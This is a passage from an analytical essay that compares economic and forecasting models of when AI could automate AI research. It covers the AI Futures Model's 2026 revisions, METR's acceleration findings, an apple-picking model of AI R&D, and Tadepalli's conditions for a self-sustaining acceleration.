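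The planner also chooses only how much to invest and when. Effective compute is the only way to automate work in this model, so nobody can discover the kind of different route to human-level AI that Yudkowsky had in mind. *GATE* treats algorithmic progress as a single multiplier that is the same at every scale, although some methods, such as the transformer, save more compute in larger runs.

The model assumes a relationship between effective compute and automation that draws on earlier work by Moravec and Cotra, and users can change this assumption. With its median settings, the model reaches artificial general intelligence in 2034. That date depends heavily on how much effective compute full automation would take, which nobody has measured. Adding a planner makes the path of investment more realistic, but it doesn't help estimate this compute requirement, which is the number that Yudkowsky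 criticised in Cotra's forecast.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published its AI Futures Model in December 2025. It mostly models inputs, with a feedback loop from AI to AI research. The group's forecasts are based on the assumption that AI developers go as fast as is technically feasible, so the model doesn't include a choice between speed and cost or a voluntary pause like OpenAI's.

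The model extends METR's time horizon as a function of effective compute until it reaches a level that corresponds to an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Before then, AI that writes code speeds up research and bends the trend upwards, while slower growth in chips or staff bends it downwards. Progress after that depends mainly on "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Faster coding helps less and less because the experiments still need chips.

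The group's previous model had put full automation of coding around 2027 or 2028. The new one put it three to five years later, mostly because the group had changed how it modelled AI's contribution to research rather than because of new data. Forecasters take on this risk when they replace a trend line with a model, since a reasonable change to one equation can shift the forecast more than a year of new data would.

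In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had shortened the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to about 4, and had lowered the horizon an Automated Coder needs from three years to one. In a simple calculation that starts from a one-hour horizon and counts 2,000 working hours in a year, these two changes cut the time needed from 69 months (12.6 doublings) to 44 months (11 doublings). METR had measured the doubling time, but the horizon an Automated Coder would need was a judgement.

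Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledged that it isn't clear whether any finite time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. They added two other ways of setting the requirement, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up the companies' programmers. For a simplified version of the second, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain (the speed-up minus 1) doubled every 5 months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20. The gain then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

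Estimates of the current speed-up varied widely. A METR study had found 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. In a survey, Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of about 4. The same calculation gives these dates:

| Speed-up in August 2026 | Doubling time of the gain | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | May 2028 |
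| 1.2 | 5 months | May 2029 |
| 4 | 5 months | September 2027 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | November 2027 |

All three methods gave similar dates in the full model, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. But all three are extrapolations, and people still trusted them to different degrees. The authors' own median dates for the Automated Coder were November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030.

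### The November revision

Less than three months later, METR reported that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. METR guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred from this that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026.

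They responded by keeping only the model's simulated futures in which AI had sped up progress by the amount METR's report implied. They then checked when those futures reached a "Superhuman AI Researcher", the point at which a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI. They also extended several simpler trends.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
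|---|---|
| Filtered AI Futures Model | February 2027 |
| Linear trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in how much of its research Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Exponential trend in self-reported speed-up | Mid-2028 |

All the authors now expect this milestone in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down.

Filtering is a standard way to use new evidence, but it works only if the model is right. Suppose a forecaster is 90% confident in a model, and thinks the new evidence had a 4% chance of appearing if the model is right and a 40% chance if it is wrong. After seeing the evidence, the forecaster should be only about 47% confident in the model. The surprise is a reason to expect faster progress, but also to doubt the equations used to convert the evidence into a date. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error in their model and reached no firm conclusions.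 The simpler trends are therefore important support, and they give later dates.

The evidence for the acceleration is also hard to check. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important data, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). METR reported no clear bottlenecks to further acceleration, but thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. This is a serious gap because bottlenecks would determine whether the acceleration is brief or lasting.

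Naam's figures in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* showed AI well behind the forecasts on real research tasks, but they don't settle the matter. Naam relied on data from OpenAI and Google because Anthropic had released nothing comparable. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi agrees with the direction of the revision but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people are treating a possibility as the default.

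### Picking the low apples

AI could double the pace of research for a while without starting a lasting acceleration. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares the undiscovered improvements in an algorithm to apples on a tree. Human researchers can reach all the apples. AI agents pick them more cheaply but can reach only the lowest ones.

Suppose agents can reach a fraction q of the apples, and a laboratory spends x on humans and y on agents. Then

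share of apples left = q × e^(−hx − ay) + (1 − q) × e^(−hx)

where h and a are the rates at which a dollar spent on humans and on agents finds apples. The first term is the low apples, which both can pick, and the second is the high ones.

The laboratory wants each dollar to find as many apples as possible. If q × a is greater than h, it starts with agents. Their returns fall as the low apples run out, and eventually another dollar would find just as much if it went to humans. This happens when spending on agents reaches

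(1/a) × ln(q(a − h) / ((1 − q)h))

From then on, the laboratory spends everything on humans. This is the simplest form of cost-minimising model, in which relative costs determine who does the research.

For example, suppose $1,000 of human work finds about 1% of the remaining apples, $1,000 of agent work finds about 10% of the remaining low ones, and agents can reach 30% of the tree. The laboratory should spend $13,500 on agents, which will find 22% of the apples. Finding as many with human work would cost $25,100, so the agents save $11,600.

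| | Reach | Spending on agents | Apples agents find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agents | 30% | $13,500 | 22% |
| Agents at half the price | 30% | $10,500 | 26% |
| Agents that reach higher | 50% | $22,000 | 44% |

The agents' reach matters much more than their price. Halving the price even reduces the laboratory's spending on agents, because they clear the low branches sooner. Extrapolating the falling price of AI would therefore be a poor way to predict how much research AI will do.

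After the agents have finished, $1,000 of human work still finds about 1% of what remains. Each new generation of agents therefore causes a one-off jump, and progress then returns to its old rate. In most other models, AI either makes human researchers faster or adds more researchers like them, which speeds up progress permanently. Those models describe the state of knowledge with a single number, whereas Cunningham and Shetty use two, because a tree that humans have picked evenly differs from one whose lower branches agents have stripped, even if the same number of apples is left.

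This also explains why running an agent for twice as long doesn't double its contribution. In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy let an agent work on a small language model for about two days. The agent tried around 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together cut training time by about 11%. Karpathy confirmed that the improvements were real and that he had missed them, but most were adjustments to settings, not new ideas.

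Real progress would look smoother than the model implies, because developers release new agents often and each human discovery can create more easy discoveries ("low apples"). A year of data from Anthropic might not be enough to distinguish a series of jumps from steady acceleration.

One jump can also lead to another if the improvements are to AI itself. Suppose each doubling of the agents' time horizon lets them find improvements that produce 0.8 of a doubling in the next generation. An initial doubling then leads to 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 and so on, for a total of five doublings, and progress then stops unless humans help. If the figure is 1.2, progress never stops. The figure depends on how many improvements are just beyond the agents' current reach. Forecasters can't learn much about this from past trends, because nobody has yet looked there. The model also leaves out the cost of experiments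 and any help that AI gives to human researchers.

### At what budget do humans become better value?

In July 2026, METR used the apple-picking idea to define an agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a human and an agent would make equal progress. The agent would make more progress on a smaller budget, and the human on a larger one. In the example with a reach of 30%, the horizon is about $34,300, which would let either find 29% of the apples.

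A laboratory that wants to save money should switch from agents to humans well before that point, after spending $13,500, when humans would find more with the next dollar than the agents would. The expenditure horizon is easier to measure than this switching point, but in the example it is about three times the amount the agents save.

METR tested six AI models on the NanoGPT speedrun, starting from record 78, a training time of about 86 seconds. It budgeted up to roughly $10,000 per model, which covered running the model and its experiments with 32 chips. METR compared the models with human contestants, whose work cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% improvement.

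The expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The apparent progress by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved a real speed-up of about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%, each equivalent to one or two human contributions. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes accounting for only 50% to 60% of those gains. Some of the rest came from brittle tricks, such as stopping the training run the first time it reached the target.

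The results depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work:

| Human cost of a 1% speed-up | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The $2,500 estimate is so rough that any row of the table is possible. The method also assumes that the cost per 1% stays constant, which METR doubts would hold for much larger improvements.

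The test may undervalue the agents in some ways. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks its set-up wasted much of that money, although a cheaper set-up probably wouldn't have changed the horizons much. Earlier agents had also contributed to record 78, so some of the easy improvements had already been made. By June 2026 an AI system held the record.

Even so, $3,300 is small compared with the roughly $250,000 of human work that had gone into the contest. By this measure, agents working alone had barely sped up NanoGPT research by mid-2026. METR's later finding at Anthropic is compatible with this, since people and AI work together there and the company's models were newer.

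### Two conditions for a lasting acceleration

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. He models a developer that divides both among many research tasks to produce as much research as possible. AI can do only some of the tasks, and doing more of one can't fully make up for neglecting another.

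AI can improve in capability, which is the share of research tasks it can do at all, and in efficiency, which is how much work it does with a given amount of computing. Neither is enough alone. If only efficiency improves, the tasks humans still have to do limit how much research speeds up. For example, if human work takes one month of a ten-month project and can't overlap with the rest, instant AI work makes the project at most ten times as fast. If only capability improves, the developer has to spread the same computing across more tasks.

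Both therefore have to improve fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. For efficiency, the condition is

growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research input > 1

so that each doubling of research effort more than doubles the amount of AI work that the same chips can do. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year and that research staff have grown 2.4-fold. On a logarithmic scale these rates are 0.92 and 0.86, and their ratio is 1.07, barely enough.

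The capability condition seems easier to meet, with a ratio of 3.45. To measure it, Tadepalli extends METR's time-horizon trend since 2023 and attributes 46% of the growth to better software. He then assumes that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the research work that AI still couldn't do.

That last assumption looks too generous. It implies that the rise in the time horizon from one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026 automated almost 99% of the work that only humans could do at the start. Yet OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. At the bottom of Tadepalli's range, where each doubling automates only about 30% of the remaining work, the capability ratio falls to about 1.4. That still meets the condition if his other estimates are right.

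Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs:

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | 49% |
| Only capability is fast enough | 37% |
| Only efficiency is fast enough | 7% |
| Neither is fast enough | 7% |

He warns that 49% is not the probability of a self-sustaining acceleration, because it depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs. The more useful result is that the rate of efficiency progress matters most. Knowing its true value would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24%. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress accelerated indefinitely, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

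Efficiency progress is also the input researchers have had most trouble measuring. Tadepalli combines four estimates, ranging from about 1.1-fold to 3.2-fold a year. The highest is based on the falling price of using AI models to answer a fixed set of science questions, and covers only about a year and a half. The lowest counts only improvements that save as much in small training runs as in large ones. His model therefore still relies on extrapolation, and its result depends most on one of the shortest and noisiest trends it uses.

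Tadepalli's model leaves out experimental compute, whereas Whitfill and colleagues treat it as the only input to new ideas. This difference largely explains why Tadepalli's model allows a self-sustaining acceleration and theirs rules one out. If every new idea needs a fixed amount of computing to test, a million AI researchers would mostly wait for chips. If researchers can replace experiments with more thought, a developer with plenty of cheap AI labour and few chips would choose research that uses less computing, as the induced-innovation hypothesis implies. Published estimates of how easily research labour and computing can replace each other range from not at all to quite easily.
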